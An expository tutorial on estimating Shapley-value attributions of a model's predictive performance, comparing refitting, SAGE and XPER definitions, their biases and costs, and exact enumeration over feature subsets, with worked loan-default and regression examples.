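# Estimating Shapley attributions of model performance: enumeration for few features, sampling for many

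## Dividing a model's performance among its features

A Shapley attribution of model performance assigns each input feature a number, and these numbers add up to the model's score on test data minus a baseline. The score can be almost any *performance metric*, a number that compares a model's predictions with the true outcomes, oriented here so that higher is better. The rule for dividing the score comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to share a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing.

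In *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2023) trained a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) to predict which car-loan borrowers would default. The data covered 7,440 borrowers from an international bank, with ten features describing the loan and the borrower. On the 30% of borrowers kept for testing, the model reached an AUC of 0.7521. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5, which leaves 0.2521 to divide among the features. The loan amount accounts for about 40% of this, or roughly 0.10 of AUC, and the borrower's time in the same job accounts for another 18%. Five more features account for 8–10% each, and the down payment accounts for almost nothing.

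Dividing a model's performance among its features requires knowing what actually happened to each borrower, whereas SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a single predicted value and doesn't use the outcome. Hué and colleagues relate the two for a model with one feature, predictions that average zero, and minus the squared error as the score. If $s$ is the feature's SHAP value for one person and $e$ is the outcome minus the prediction, the feature's contribution to performance for that person is $2es + s^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the predictions. A feature that raises the prediction therefore helps when the outcome is above the prediction and can hurt when it is below. In the loan data, the loan amount accounts for about 40% of the performance but only 28% of the total by average absolute SHAP value, while the car price's share is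 more than twice as large under SHAP.

### Subset values, orderings and the Shapley value

A model has $q$ features, and $S$ is a subset of them. The *subset value* $v(S)$ is the model's performance when only the features in $S$ carry their real information. The *marginal contribution* of feature $j$ to $S$ is the change in performance from adding $j$ to $S$, $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$.

Marginal contributions depend on the company, which is why no single one of them will do as a measure of importance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, give two examples. If two perfectly correlated features both predict the outcome well, dropping either one from the full model costs nothing, and both look useless. If two features work mainly in combination, testing each on its own understates them both. The Shapley value averages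 over all the possible companies:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,q\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(q-|S|-1)!}{q!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The same number is an average over orderings. Add the features one at a time in some order $\pi$, note how much the score changes when $j$ arrives, and average over all $q!$ orders:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{q!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_j(\pi)\cup\{j\})-v(P_j(\pi))\bigr],$$

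where $P_j(\pi)$ is the set of features ahead of $j$ in $\pi$. The two formulas agree because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the members of $S$ ahead of $j$ and $(q-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the rest behind it. The weight in the subset formula is just the share of orderings in which exactly $S$ comes first. It follows that each subset size from 0 to $q-1$ has the same total weight, $1/q$. The empty set has all of its size's weight to itself, whereas a subset of middling size shares it with a great many others.

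Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024) illustrate the arithmetic with a small example in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*. They simulated three correlated features, fitted a linear regression for every subset of them on 50 rows, and computed R² on 50 other rows. Here R² is the fractional reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero.

| Features used | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
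|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.69 | −0.43 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each other feature alone and 1/3 for the other two together. Adding feature 1 to the empty set raises R² by 0.81, adding it to feature 2 raises R² by 0.23, to feature 3 by 1.25 and to both by 0.23, so its Shapley value is 0.81/3 + 0.23/6 + 1.25/6 + 0.23/3 = 0.59. Features 2 and 3 get 0.47 and −0.14, and the three values sum to 0.92. Almost all of the −0.14 comes from the poor performance of the model that uses feature 3 alone, since adding feature 3 to any non-empty subset changes R² by at most 0.01.

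### From R² to other metrics

Statisticians reached the same formula without game theory. The method apparently begins with a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who measured a regressor's importance by the increase in R² that it brings, averaged over all orders of entry (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, 2026). With two regressors, each gets the variance that it alone explains plus half of the variance that they explain jointly, as a share of the total (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021). The proposal attracted little attention at first, presumably because it requires so many regressions, 1,024 for just ten regressors.

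Others rediscovered it under other names. Kruskal called it "averaging over orderings" in the 1980s. In 1991, Chevan and Sutherland extended the idea to other measures of fit and to nonlinear models, under the name "hierarchical partitioning". Stufken pointed out in 1992 that this was the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin used the game-theoretic framework explicitly in 2001, still for the R² of a linear regression. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) reports that they also suggested averaging over a moderate number of random orderings to save time.

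The explicit link to Shapley added a justification, because his value is the only rule that meets a set of conditions usually given as four axioms. *Efficiency* means that the values sum to the full score minus the score with no features, $v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)$. *Symmetry* means that two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same value. The *null* axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any subset. *Linearity* means that if one metric is the sum of two others, a feature's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

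Efficiency means that the Shapley values sum to the full model's score minus the baseline $v(\emptyset)$, so the baseline matters as much as the score. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that subtracting a constant from every subset value leaves the Shapley values unchanged, since they depend only on differences. One can therefore still rank features using a metric such as the log-likelihood, which is not zero for an empty model, but their values do not add up to the metric itself.

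Some researchers doubt that the axioms suit this use. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask why an importance measure should depend on how a feature behaves in all submodels when most submodels predict badly. Feature 3 above illustrates this problem. They also doubt that importance should be additive when features interact, and they find the resulting numbers hard to interpret. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated an outcome that depends on only one of two features, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. The irrelevant feature still got a Shapley value above zero, which can mislead anyone who uses the values to decide which variables matter scientifically. This is an objection to choosing the Shapley value as the target, and those who do choose it still need a way to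 compute it.

### Three ways to leave features out

The formulas need $v(S)$ for subsets that leave out some features, but a trained model needs all ten loan features and has no input value for "unknown". *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) compares 26 explanation methods and finds several ways to handle missing features, including inserting neutral values, averaging over a distribution of values and training a separate model for each subset. Three definitions of $v(S)$ matter most for dividing up performance. Let $f$ be the trained model, $X_S$ the features in $S$, $X_{\bar S}$ the left-out features, and $g(Y,\hat y)$ the score of prediction $\hat y$ against outcome $Y$.

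| Definition | Subset value $v(S)$ | Baseline $v(\emptyset)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | $\max_h \mathrm{E}[g(Y,h(X_S))]$ | score of the best constant prediction |
| Marginalising the prediction (SAGE) | $\mathrm{E}[g(Y,\mathrm{E}[f(X)\mid X_S])]$ | score when everyone gets the model's mean prediction |
| Marginalising the score (XPER) | $\mathrm{E}_{Y,X_S}\,\mathrm{E}_{X_{\bar S}}[g(Y,f(X_S,X_{\bar S}))]$ | score of the same model if outcomes were independent of the features |

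*Refitting* trains a new model on the features in $S$ alone. The table shows the ideal version, where $h$ is the best possible model for each subset. The other two definitions keep the original model and average over values of the left-out features. Covert and colleagues' SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) averages the predictions and then scores the average. Hué and colleagues' XPER (explainable performance) scores each prediction and then averages the scores.

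The order of those two steps changes the result. For squared error, the average of $(y-f)^2$ over the left-out features equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. So if both methods draw the left-out features from the same distribution, XPER's value for a subset is lower than SAGE's by that variance, averaged over the test data. The difference is largest for the empty subset and zero for the full one.

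The three baselines are all 0.5 for AUC but differ for R². A constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5 because it ties every pair of rows, and a model whose features are unrelated to the outcome has the same AUC in expectation. For R², refitting starts from zero, and SAGE starts from about zero as long as the model's mean prediction matches the mean outcome. XPER starts below zero, because predictions that vary independently of the outcome do worse than a constant. If outcomes and features are independent and the predictions have the right mean, the expected squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(f)$, so R² is $-\mathrm{Var}(f)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. For a well-fitted linear regression, this is minus the original R².

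Hué, Hurlin and colleagues check this by simulation in *Appendices to "Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance"*. Their two-feature regression had a test R² of 0.5544, which XPER divided into a baseline of −0.4761 and contributions of 0.0948 and 0.9357. When they replaced the features with pure noise but kept the coefficients, R² fell to −0.4538, close to the baseline. A regression trained from scratch on the noise scored −0.0030. Because the baseline is negative, the two contributions add up to 1.03, nearly twice the model's R². This is not an error, but the contributions mean little unless the baseline is reported with them.

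### The dispute over refitting

Hué and colleagues reject refitting for their purpose. A regression that lacks a relevant feature suffers from omitted-variable bias, in which the coefficients of features correlated with the missing one absorb part of its effect. In their view, this misspecification distorts the Shapley value and can make the division of performance unreliable. Refitting also produces models different from the one the bank runs, which is the one its validation team wants to know about.

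Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, instead estimate the best performance that anyone could achieve with each subset of features, a property of the population that does not depend on any particular fitted model. Their example is a hospital administrator deciding which patient measurements to collect. If the hospital stops recording one measurement, it will train its next model without it, and that model will pick up whatever the other measurements reveal about the missing one. The administrator needs an estimate that includes this absorption, which Hué and colleagues call a distortion.

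The omitted-variable argument is a strong objection to refitting when the goal is to describe a fixed model, but a weak one when the goal is to measure the predictive information in the data. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) argue more generally that when features are dependent, the proper target depends on the goal. They distinguish statistical importance, which concerns the population, from algorithmic importance, which concerns one fitted predictor.

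Extreme cases from Verdinelli and Wasserman show that refitted values can differ greatly from a model's coefficients. Suppose that the outcome depends on feature 1 alone, with coefficient $\beta$, and that all $q$ features are identical copies with variance 1. Under refitting with squared error, feature 1 gets only $\beta^2/q$, because any copy predicts the outcome equally well. Suppose instead that the outcome depends on every feature except feature 1, each with coefficient $\gamma$. Feature 1 then gets as much as each of the others. (Verdinelli and Wasserman give its value as $\gamma^2q^2$, but symmetry and efficiency imply $\gamma^2(q-1)^2/q$, which still grows with $q$.) XPER would give feature 1 exactly zero if its coefficient in the fitted model were zero, because changing that feature would not change any prediction.

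Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE and ideal refitting have identical subset values when the model is already optimal, meaning it predicts the true conditional mean under squared error or the true class probabilities under cross-entropy loss. The proof requires averaging over the left-out features using their *conditional* distribution given the features in $S$. That distribution is hard to estimate, so their algorithm draws the left-out values from the *marginal* distribution, which ignores the features in $S$. When features are correlated, this breaks the equality and can produce combinations of values that never occur in real data. Covert and colleagues consider marginal sampling a defect and hope that later work will make it unnecessary. XPER's published formula also fills in the left-out features without regard to the others.

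"The Shapley value of a feature for performance" can thus refer to several different quantities, and an estimator can be accurate for only one of them at a time. A SAGE estimate may differ from a refitted value on the same data without containing any error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend defining the theoretical quantity before choosing an estimator, and *iSAGE* (2023) distinguishes "SAGE values", the target quantities, from the "SAGE estimator", the procedure that approximates them.

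### The case with a formula

For one combination of model, metric and data, no averaging over subsets is necessary. Take a linear model with coefficients $\hat\beta_j$, features that are uncorrelated in the test population, and R² as the metric. The XPER value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j=\frac{2\hat\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Expanding the squared error shows why. Assume for simplicity that all variables have mean zero. Feature $j$ enters the expected squared error through $\hat\beta_j^2\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ and $-2\hat\beta_j\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_j)$. Replacing $x_j$ with a value from another row leaves the variance term unchanged but removes the covariance term, because another row's value is unrelated to this row's outcome. Restoring feature $j$ therefore lowers the squared error by $2\hat\beta_j\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_j)$ regardless of which other features are present, so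 all of its marginal contributions are equal.

The formula closely matches the simulation with a test R² of 0.5544. The true coefficients were 1 and 3, each feature had variance 1 and the noise had variance 10, so $\mathrm{Var}(y)=20$ and the formula predicts 0.1 and 0.9. The estimates were 0.0948 and 0.9357. The coefficient comes from the training data and the covariance from the test data. If their signs disagree, the feature's value is negative, which means the feature makes the model perform worse on the test data.

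The same algebra for SAGE gives $[2\hat\beta_j\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_j)-\hat\beta_j^2\mathrm{Var}(x_j)]/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. When $\hat\beta_j$ equals the true least-squares coefficient, this reduces to the squared correlation between $x_j$ and $y$. Refitting gives the same value, and XPER gives twice that value. Even in this simple setting, the choice of definition changes the reported numbers, though not their ranking.

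If features are correlated, the formula still works but needs extra covariance terms, because the squared error of a linear model involves the features only one or two at a time. It does not extend to most other metrics or models. Accuracy depends on whether a prediction falls above or below a threshold, and AUC depends on which of two rows has the higher predicted risk. Either result can depend on all the features at once, even when the model that produces the risk score is linear. In a non-linear model such as a boosted tree, the effect of one feature on the prediction varies with the values of the others. Hué and colleagues list no closed form for the contributions to accuracy, precision, sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Without one, the value of each subset has to be computed separately, and $q$ features have $2^q$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and 1,048,576 for twenty.

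### Bias, variance and cost

Beyond a modest number of features, one has to estimate the Shapley values from only some of the subsets or orderings. Three properties describe how well an estimator $\hat\phi_j$ does this. Its *bias*, $\mathrm{E}[\hat\phi_j]-\phi_j$, is the gap between its average over many repetitions and the true Shapley value. Its *variance*, $\mathrm{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_j-\mathrm{E}[\hat\phi_j])^2\bigr]$, is the spread of the repetitions around their average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The third property is the amount of computing the estimator needs, which depends on the number $m$ of subset values and on how much computing each one takes.

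Covert and colleagues show that the variance of their estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of sampling steps, so halving the typical random error takes four times as many steps. More sampling does not remove every bias, however. If the target is the SAGE value with conditional averaging and the features are correlated, drawing the left-out features from the marginal distribution introduces a bias that remains no matter how many orderings are sampled. The same procedure does not have this bias if the target is the marginal version.

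The repetitions in these definitions can differ in both the data and the sampled subsets, since both depend partly on chance. Williamson and Feng split the error of their refitting estimator into a part from having finitely many observations, a part from sampling only some of the subsets, and a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples. Computing all $2^q$ subset values removes the error from sampling subsets but does not change the error from having finite data.

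The computation needed for one subset's value depends on how that value is defined. Refitting takes a full training run. Marginalising takes no training, but for $n$ test rows and $B$ background rows (the rows that supply values for the left-out features) it takes up to $n\times B$ predictions from the original model. With 2,000 of each, that is up to four million predictions per subset.

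## Estimating the performance of one feature subset

Errors in $v(S)$ carry over into the Shapley values. Sampling more subsets or orderings can't remove a bias that recurs in every evaluation, and the size of that bias depends on the method for leaving features out.

### Averaging the score: XPER

Hué and colleagues estimate XPER's subset value with a double average over the test rows:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}G\bigl(y_i;\,x_i^{S},\,x_u^{\bar S};\,\hat\delta\bigr).$$

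We keep test row $i$'s outcome and its values for the features in $S$, and copy the remaining features from row $u$. We then run the model on this composite row and score the prediction against $y_i$. Here $G$ is one row's contribution to the metric, and $\hat\delta$ is anything the metric needs from the whole sample, such as the variance of the outcomes for R². If $S$ contains only the loan amount, each composite row combines one borrower's loan amount with another borrower's values for the other nine features, and we score the prediction against whether the first borrower defaulted.

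The loan data have $n = 2{,}232$ test rows, so one subset takes $n^2$, or about five million, predictions. The full and empty subsets need only $n$ predictions because their composite rows are all original rows. The other 1,022 subsets of ten features would take about 5.1 billion predictions. Using only $B$ of the rows as background rows reduces the number of predictions per subset to $nB$.

The double average has a small bias, because it also pairs each row with itself. When $u=i$, the composite row is the original row, and its score is the full model's score whatever $S$ is. This happens in $n$ of the $n^2$ terms. Let $\tilde v(S)$ be the average over the other $n(n-1)$ terms, and hold $\hat\delta$ fixed. Then

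$$\hat v(S)=\tfrac1n\,\hat v(\text{all})+\bigl(1-\tfrac1n\bigr)\,\tilde v(S).$$

The first term is the same for every subset, so it cancels from every marginal contribution. This leaves $\hat\phi_j=(1-1/n)\,\tilde\phi_j$, where $\tilde\phi_j$ is the Shapley value computed from $\tilde v$. Since $\tilde v(S)$ only combines different rows, which are independent, it has no such bias. Every attribution therefore shrinks by the same factor, and the difference goes into the baseline. In the R² simulation with 1,000 test rows, the larger contribution of 0.9357 is too small by about 0.0009. The shrinkage reaches 5% only when the test set has as few as 20 rows. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ corrects it, and taking background rows from a separate dataset avoids it.

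### Metrics that depend on the whole sample

For R², $\hat\delta$ is the variance of the outcomes, and for sensitivity it is the share of positive outcomes. Neither depends on the predictions, so all subsets can use the same value. AUC is more complicated because a defaulter's contribution also depends on other borrowers' scores. Up to scaling, this contribution is the share of non-defaulters with a lower predicted risk.

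Suppose we replaced the left-out features of row $i$ but compared its new score with the other rows' original scores. With no features kept, row $i$ gets the score of a random borrower. If a share $\pi$ of borrowers default, a defaulter with such a score outranks a non-defaulter with probability $\pi\,\mathrm{AUC}+(1-\pi)/2$, because the random borrower is a defaulter with probability $\pi$. By the same argument, a non-defaulter ranks below a defaulter with probability $(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUC}+\pi/2$. AUC weights the two groups equally, so the baseline is the average of these two probabilities, $(\mathrm{AUC}+0.5)/2$. For the loan model this is 0.626 instead of 0.5, so the baseline would include half of the performance that should be divided among the features.

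The comparison scores must therefore be recalculated for each subset. In a simulation by Hué and colleagues with an AUC of 0.7775, the estimated baseline was 0.4984, but it would have been near 0.64 with fixed comparison scores.

The two rows in a comparison can take their left-out features from the same background row or from different ones. If the risk score is a sum of one term per feature, using the same background row adds the same amount to both scores, so $v(S)$ is the AUC of the kept terms alone. With different background rows, the left-out terms act as noise and lower the AUC. In both versions, $v(S)$ goes from 0.5 with no features to the model's full AUC with all of them, but the two versions can divide this difference among the features differently, so anyone reporting a Shapley decomposition of AUC should say which one they used.

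### Averaging the predictions: SAGE

SAGE also builds composite rows, but it averages their predictions before scoring them. For a loss $\ell$, the estimate is

$$\hat v(S)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\Bigl(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}f\bigl(x_i^{S},x_b^{\bar S}\bigr),\;y_i\Bigr).$$

The cost is again $nB$ predictions, but $B$ now affects the bias as well as the variance. For one test row, let $\mu_S$ be the average prediction over infinitely many background rows, and let $\sigma_S^2$ be the variance of the prediction from one background row to the next, with the kept features fixed. The average of $B$ independent predictions, $\bar f_B$, has mean $\mu_S$ and variance $\sigma_S^2/B$. Its expected squared error is

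$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[(y-\bar f_B)^2\bigr]=(y-\mu_S)^2+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{B}.$$

The estimated loss is too high by $\sigma_S^2/B$. This excess is zero when all features are kept, because nothing varies, and $\mathrm{Var}(f)/B$ when none are kept. The attributions sum to the difference between these two losses, so their sum is too large by $\mathrm{Var}(f)/B$.

The earlier two-feature regression, with coefficients 1 and 3, shows the size of the effect. Its predictions and noise each have variance 10. The table gives expected squared errors and the resulting attributions, assuming the model has the true coefficients.

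| | Exact average | $B=10$ | $B=10$, exact baseline | $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with no features | 20 | 21 | 20 | 30 |
| Loss with feature 1 | 19 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 28 |
| Loss with feature 2 | 11 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12 |
| Loss with both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attribution of feature 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Attribution of feature 2 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 18 |
| Sum of attributions | 10 | 11 | 10 | 20 |

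With ten background rows, the attributions sum to 11 instead of 10. When features are independent, each feature's attribution is too high by $1/B$ times its Shapley effect, which is its Shapley share of the variance of the predictions. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) named this quantity in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. It measures how much a feature changes the predictions, whether or not it improves them. A feature that the model uses but that is unrelated to the outcome has a negative SAGE value, and using too few background rows makes it look less harmful than it is.

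The "exact baseline" column corresponds to the algorithm that Covert and colleagues printed. They score the empty subset with the mean prediction over all rows of the dataset and use $B$ draws for every other subset. This makes the total almost exactly right, but it doesn't remove the bias from the subsets between the empty and full ones. Each of the $q$ features' attributions is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/(qB)$ lower than it would be with $B$ draws throughout. In the example, feature 1's attribution drops to 0.6, which is 40% below its true value of 1, but the attributions still sum to 10, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. With 512 background rows, the error in feature 1 is under 1%.

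For squared error, dividing the sample variance of each row's $B$ predictions by $B$ and subtracting the result from that row's loss removes the bias for any $B$ of at least two. Cross-entropy has no equally simple exact correction. To second order, its bias is about $\sigma_S^2/(2Bp^2)$, where $p$ is the average predicted probability of the class that occurred, so the bias is worst for rows where the model gave the true class a low probability.

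XPER avoids this problem because its inner average is taken over the scores themselves, and the mean of $B$ scores has the same expectation for every $B$. Using few background rows makes it noisier but no more biased. With a single draw, SAGE gives exactly the XPER values of 2 and 18, or 0.1 and 0.9 of R², as the last column of the table shows. A SAGE estimate with a small $B$ is therefore partway between the SAGE and XPER values.

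### Using the same background rows for every subset

A Shapley value depends on differences between subset values, and estimates of these differences vary less when both subsets use the same background rows. In the regression above, adding feature 1 to the empty set changes the average prediction for one test row. If the two subsets use separately drawn background rows, the variance of the estimated change is $10/B$ from the empty set plus $9/B$ from the subset containing feature 1, or $19/B$ in total. Sharing the rows cancels the error from feature 2, which appears in both averages, and leaves a variance of $1/B$. The gain is smaller when features interact, because the errors cancel only in part.

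XPER's double average automatically uses the same rows for every subset. The published SAGE algorithm draws new values at every step, but Covert and colleagues used a fixed set of background rows in their experiments. The set had 512 rows for three of the datasets, 128 for images of handwritten digits, and all 334 training rows for a breast cancer dataset.

The sampling error of a fixed background set recurs in every ordering and never averages out, so the estimates converge to the answer for those particular 512 rows. One way to avoid this is to draw a new background set for each ordering and use it throughout that ordering. The differences within an ordering then stay steady, and the errors of different sets average out. The bias of $\mathrm{Var}(f)/B$ remains in either case.

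Memory also limits $B$. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that includes SAGE and notes that larger background samples give more stable values but take more time and memory on large datasets.

### What conditional draws require

All the composite rows so far use marginal draws, which need only a list of background rows. Conditional draws need a model of how the left-out features are distributed given the kept ones, and that distribution depends on the subset and the test row. If the subset includes loan size, a borrower with a large loan needs draws from people with large loans, and adding age to the subset narrows the group further. The same background rows can no longer be used for all subsets, although the sampler can still use the same random numbers each time.

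Burk and colleagues offer three samplers for conditional SAGE. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, which makes it fast but restricts it to continuous features. Another uses conditional inference trees, a type of decision tree that also handles categorical features. The third uses adversarial random forests and is more flexible but slower. Any sampler's errors affect $v(S)$, and drawing more values from a wrong distribution doesn't correct them.

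Marginal draws also have a drawback. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) prove that SAGE estimates approach the values of the ideal model only under certain assumptions. With marginal draws, one assumption is that every combination of feature values has a probability density above some positive minimum. They call this assumption strong because it limits how closely features can depend on each other. Without it, accuracy on real data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for the unrealistic rows that marginal draws can create. Conditional draws don't need this assumption, but marginal draws may still be better for describing how a fixed model uses its inputs, because they give exactly zero to any feature the model ignores.

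### Splitting a budget between orderings and draws

A sampling method has to divide its computing budget among orderings, test rows for each ordering (outer draws) and background values for each test row (inner draws). Song and colleagues discuss this allocation for Shapley effects. Later authors usually report their advice as one outer draw, three inner draws and as many orderings as the budget allows. In *Shapley effects*, Bachoc follows this advice in taking three inner draws.

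A short calculation supports the single outer draw. Suppose that the marginal contribution of a feature has variance $\sigma_o^2$ between orderings and variance $\sigma_w^2$ between test rows within an ordering. With $K$ orderings and $M$ test rows each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\Bigl(\sigma_o^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}\Bigr)=\frac{M\sigma_o^2+\sigma_w^2}{KM}.$$

For a fixed total $KM$, this is smallest at $M=1$, because a new ordering with a new test row averages out both sources of variation, while another test row in the same ordering averages out only one. The printed SAGE algorithm uses $M=1$, drawing one random row for each random ordering. This doesn't work for AUC, which can't be computed from a single row.

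Three inner draws are enough for Shapley effects but too few for uncorrected SAGE. For Shapley effects, the subset value is an average conditional variance, and the sample variance that Bachoc uses to estimate it is unbiased with as few as two draws. XPER also needs only one background row per test row. With three inner draws, uncorrected SAGE would overstate the total by $\mathrm{Var}(f)/3$, which gives 13.3 instead of 10 in the regression example.

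Covert and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the correct values when the numbers of outer and inner draws both increase without limit. With $T$ predictions per subset and $B$ fresh inner draws for each outer draw, the squared bias is proportional to $1/B^2$ and the variance is roughly proportional to $B/T$. Their sum is smallest when $B$ grows with the cube root of $T$, so eight times as many predictions call for twice as many inner draws and four times as many outer draws. For squared error, subtracting the sample variance takes fewer predictions, because it corrects the bias that a small $B$ causes.

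### Refitting without training every model from scratch

Refitting needs no background rows, but it has to train a model for every subset. If training one model takes a minute, training on all subsets of ten features takes 17 hours, and training on all subsets of twenty takes two years. Least-squares regression avoids much of this work because nested subsets can share most of the computation. Other models need shortcuts, and most of these change the estimates somewhat.

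The most common shortcut is to tune the model once, on all the features, and reuse the settings for every subset. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, did this in simulations where they knew the true importance of every feature. They warn that settings suited to the full model may not suit a smaller one. The problem was clearest when the outcome depended only on products of features, so that no feature had predictive value by itself. For each feature, they trained a model on that feature alone and measured its improvement over a constant prediction. The absolute values of these improvements should have summed to zero, but for three kinds of boosted trees the sum averaged between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome. They suggest that reusing the number of trees chosen for the full model may have increased overfitting in the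 single-feature models.

An error of this kind affects all the Shapley values. If $v(\{j\})$ is too low by $\varepsilon$, feature $j$ loses $\varepsilon/q$ and each other feature gains $\varepsilon/(q(q-1))$. Using validation data to decide when to stop training, separately for each subset, would limit such errors with little extra computation.

*Warm starts* save training time rather than tuning time. Training for $S\cup\{j\}$ begins from the parameters already found for $S$. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which has a single best solution, the starting point only affects how long training takes. A neural network can reach different solutions from different starting points. Its score for a subset may then depend on the order in which the features were added, but the Shapley formula requires a score that depends only on which features are in the subset.

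Another approach is to train a single model with *masked inputs*. In each training step, one hides a random subset of the features and marks them as missing. Under squared error, the best prediction for visible features $X_S$ is $\mathrm{E}[Y\mid X_S]$, whichever other subsets appear in training. A perfectly trained masked model would therefore reproduce ideal refitting for all $2^q$ subsets, using one training run in total and $n$ predictions per subset. In practice, the model shares its capacity and training time among all the subsets, so it can do worse than a dedicated model on any of them. One can check this with little extra computation by training dedicated models for a few subsets of different sizes and comparing their performance with the masked model's.

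*Tabular foundation models* remove the training step. They are neural networks, pretrained on many tables, that take the labelled training rows as context and predict new rows without changing any weights. To leave a feature out, one deletes its column from both the context and the test rows. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with boosted trees on 200 or 1,000 training rows and 10 or 50 features. For models using only one feature and a nonlinear outcome, the typical error in a feature's share of the total importance was 0.014 for TabPFN-3, 0.019 for TabICLv2, and 0.053–0.098 for the boosted trees. On the outcomes made only of products, where the improvements should have summed to zero, the sums were 0.07 and 0.32 times the outcome's variance.

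Some of this advantage may come from the tuning shortcut, which handicapped the boosted trees. The gap was also narrower in two other comparisons. When the study removed one feature at a time from the full set, the foundation models still had smaller errors on the product outcomes (0.027 and 0.028, against 0.044–0.058), but they were not consistently better at identifying which features mattered. With conditional SAGE, which keeps the full model fixed, the two families ranked the features about equally well. The refitting results cover only subsets of one feature and of all but one, not the middle-sized subsets that make up most of a Shapley calculation.

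These models still need a lot of computation without a training step, because they have to process the context again for every subset. To limit computation, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reduced TabPFN-3's ensemble from the default eight members to four and ran SAGE only with ten features, on 128 evaluation rows.

Refitted values also vary with random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights. Burk and colleagues recommend refitting such models several times, which multiplies the computation again. Averaging the predictions of several models trained for a subset and scoring the average is better than averaging their separate scores. Paillard and colleagues show that when models learn slowly from data, the main error in an importance estimate comes from *excess risk*, the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest possible loss. Averaging predictions reduces this gap for any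 convex loss, while averaging scores leaves it unchanged. In their simulations with 20 features, averaging predictions gave more accurate importances for both random forests and neural networks.

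## Few features: evaluating every subset

When a model has few features, one can apply the Shapley formula directly. This method, *enumeration*, has two stages:

1. List all $2^q$ subsets, compute $v(S)$ once for each, and store the results in a table. A convenient label for a subset is a binary number with one digit per feature, so that with three features 101 stands for the subset of features 1 and 3.
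2. For each feature $j$, go through the subsets that lack $j$. Look up $v(S)$ and $v(S\cup\{j\})$, whose labels differ only in digit $j$, multiply the difference by $|S|!\,(q-|S|-1)!/q!$, and add up the products.

Almost all the computing goes into the first stage, because the second never runs the model. With twenty features, the table takes up about 8 megabytes, and the second stage's sums need about ten million subtractions, which take a laptop less than a second. ModelOriented, which documents R packages for explaining models, likewise says that listing the subsets takes little computing, while evaluating the model takes a lot.

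Collecting the terms by subset gives an equivalent formula, in which every stored value appears once for each feature:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{v(S)}{|S|\binom{q}{|S|}}-\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{v(S)}{(q-|S|)\binom{q}{|S|}}.$$

A subset's value has a positive weight in the attribution of each feature it contains and a negative weight in the attribution of every other feature. The weights for the three-feature regression of Bell and colleagues are as follows.

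| Subset | $v(S)$ (R²) | Weight for feature 1 | Weight for feature 2 | Weight for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| 3 | −0.43 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| 1, 3 | 0.82 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2, 3 | 0.69 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.92 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Shapley value** | | **0.59** | **0.47** | **−0.14** |

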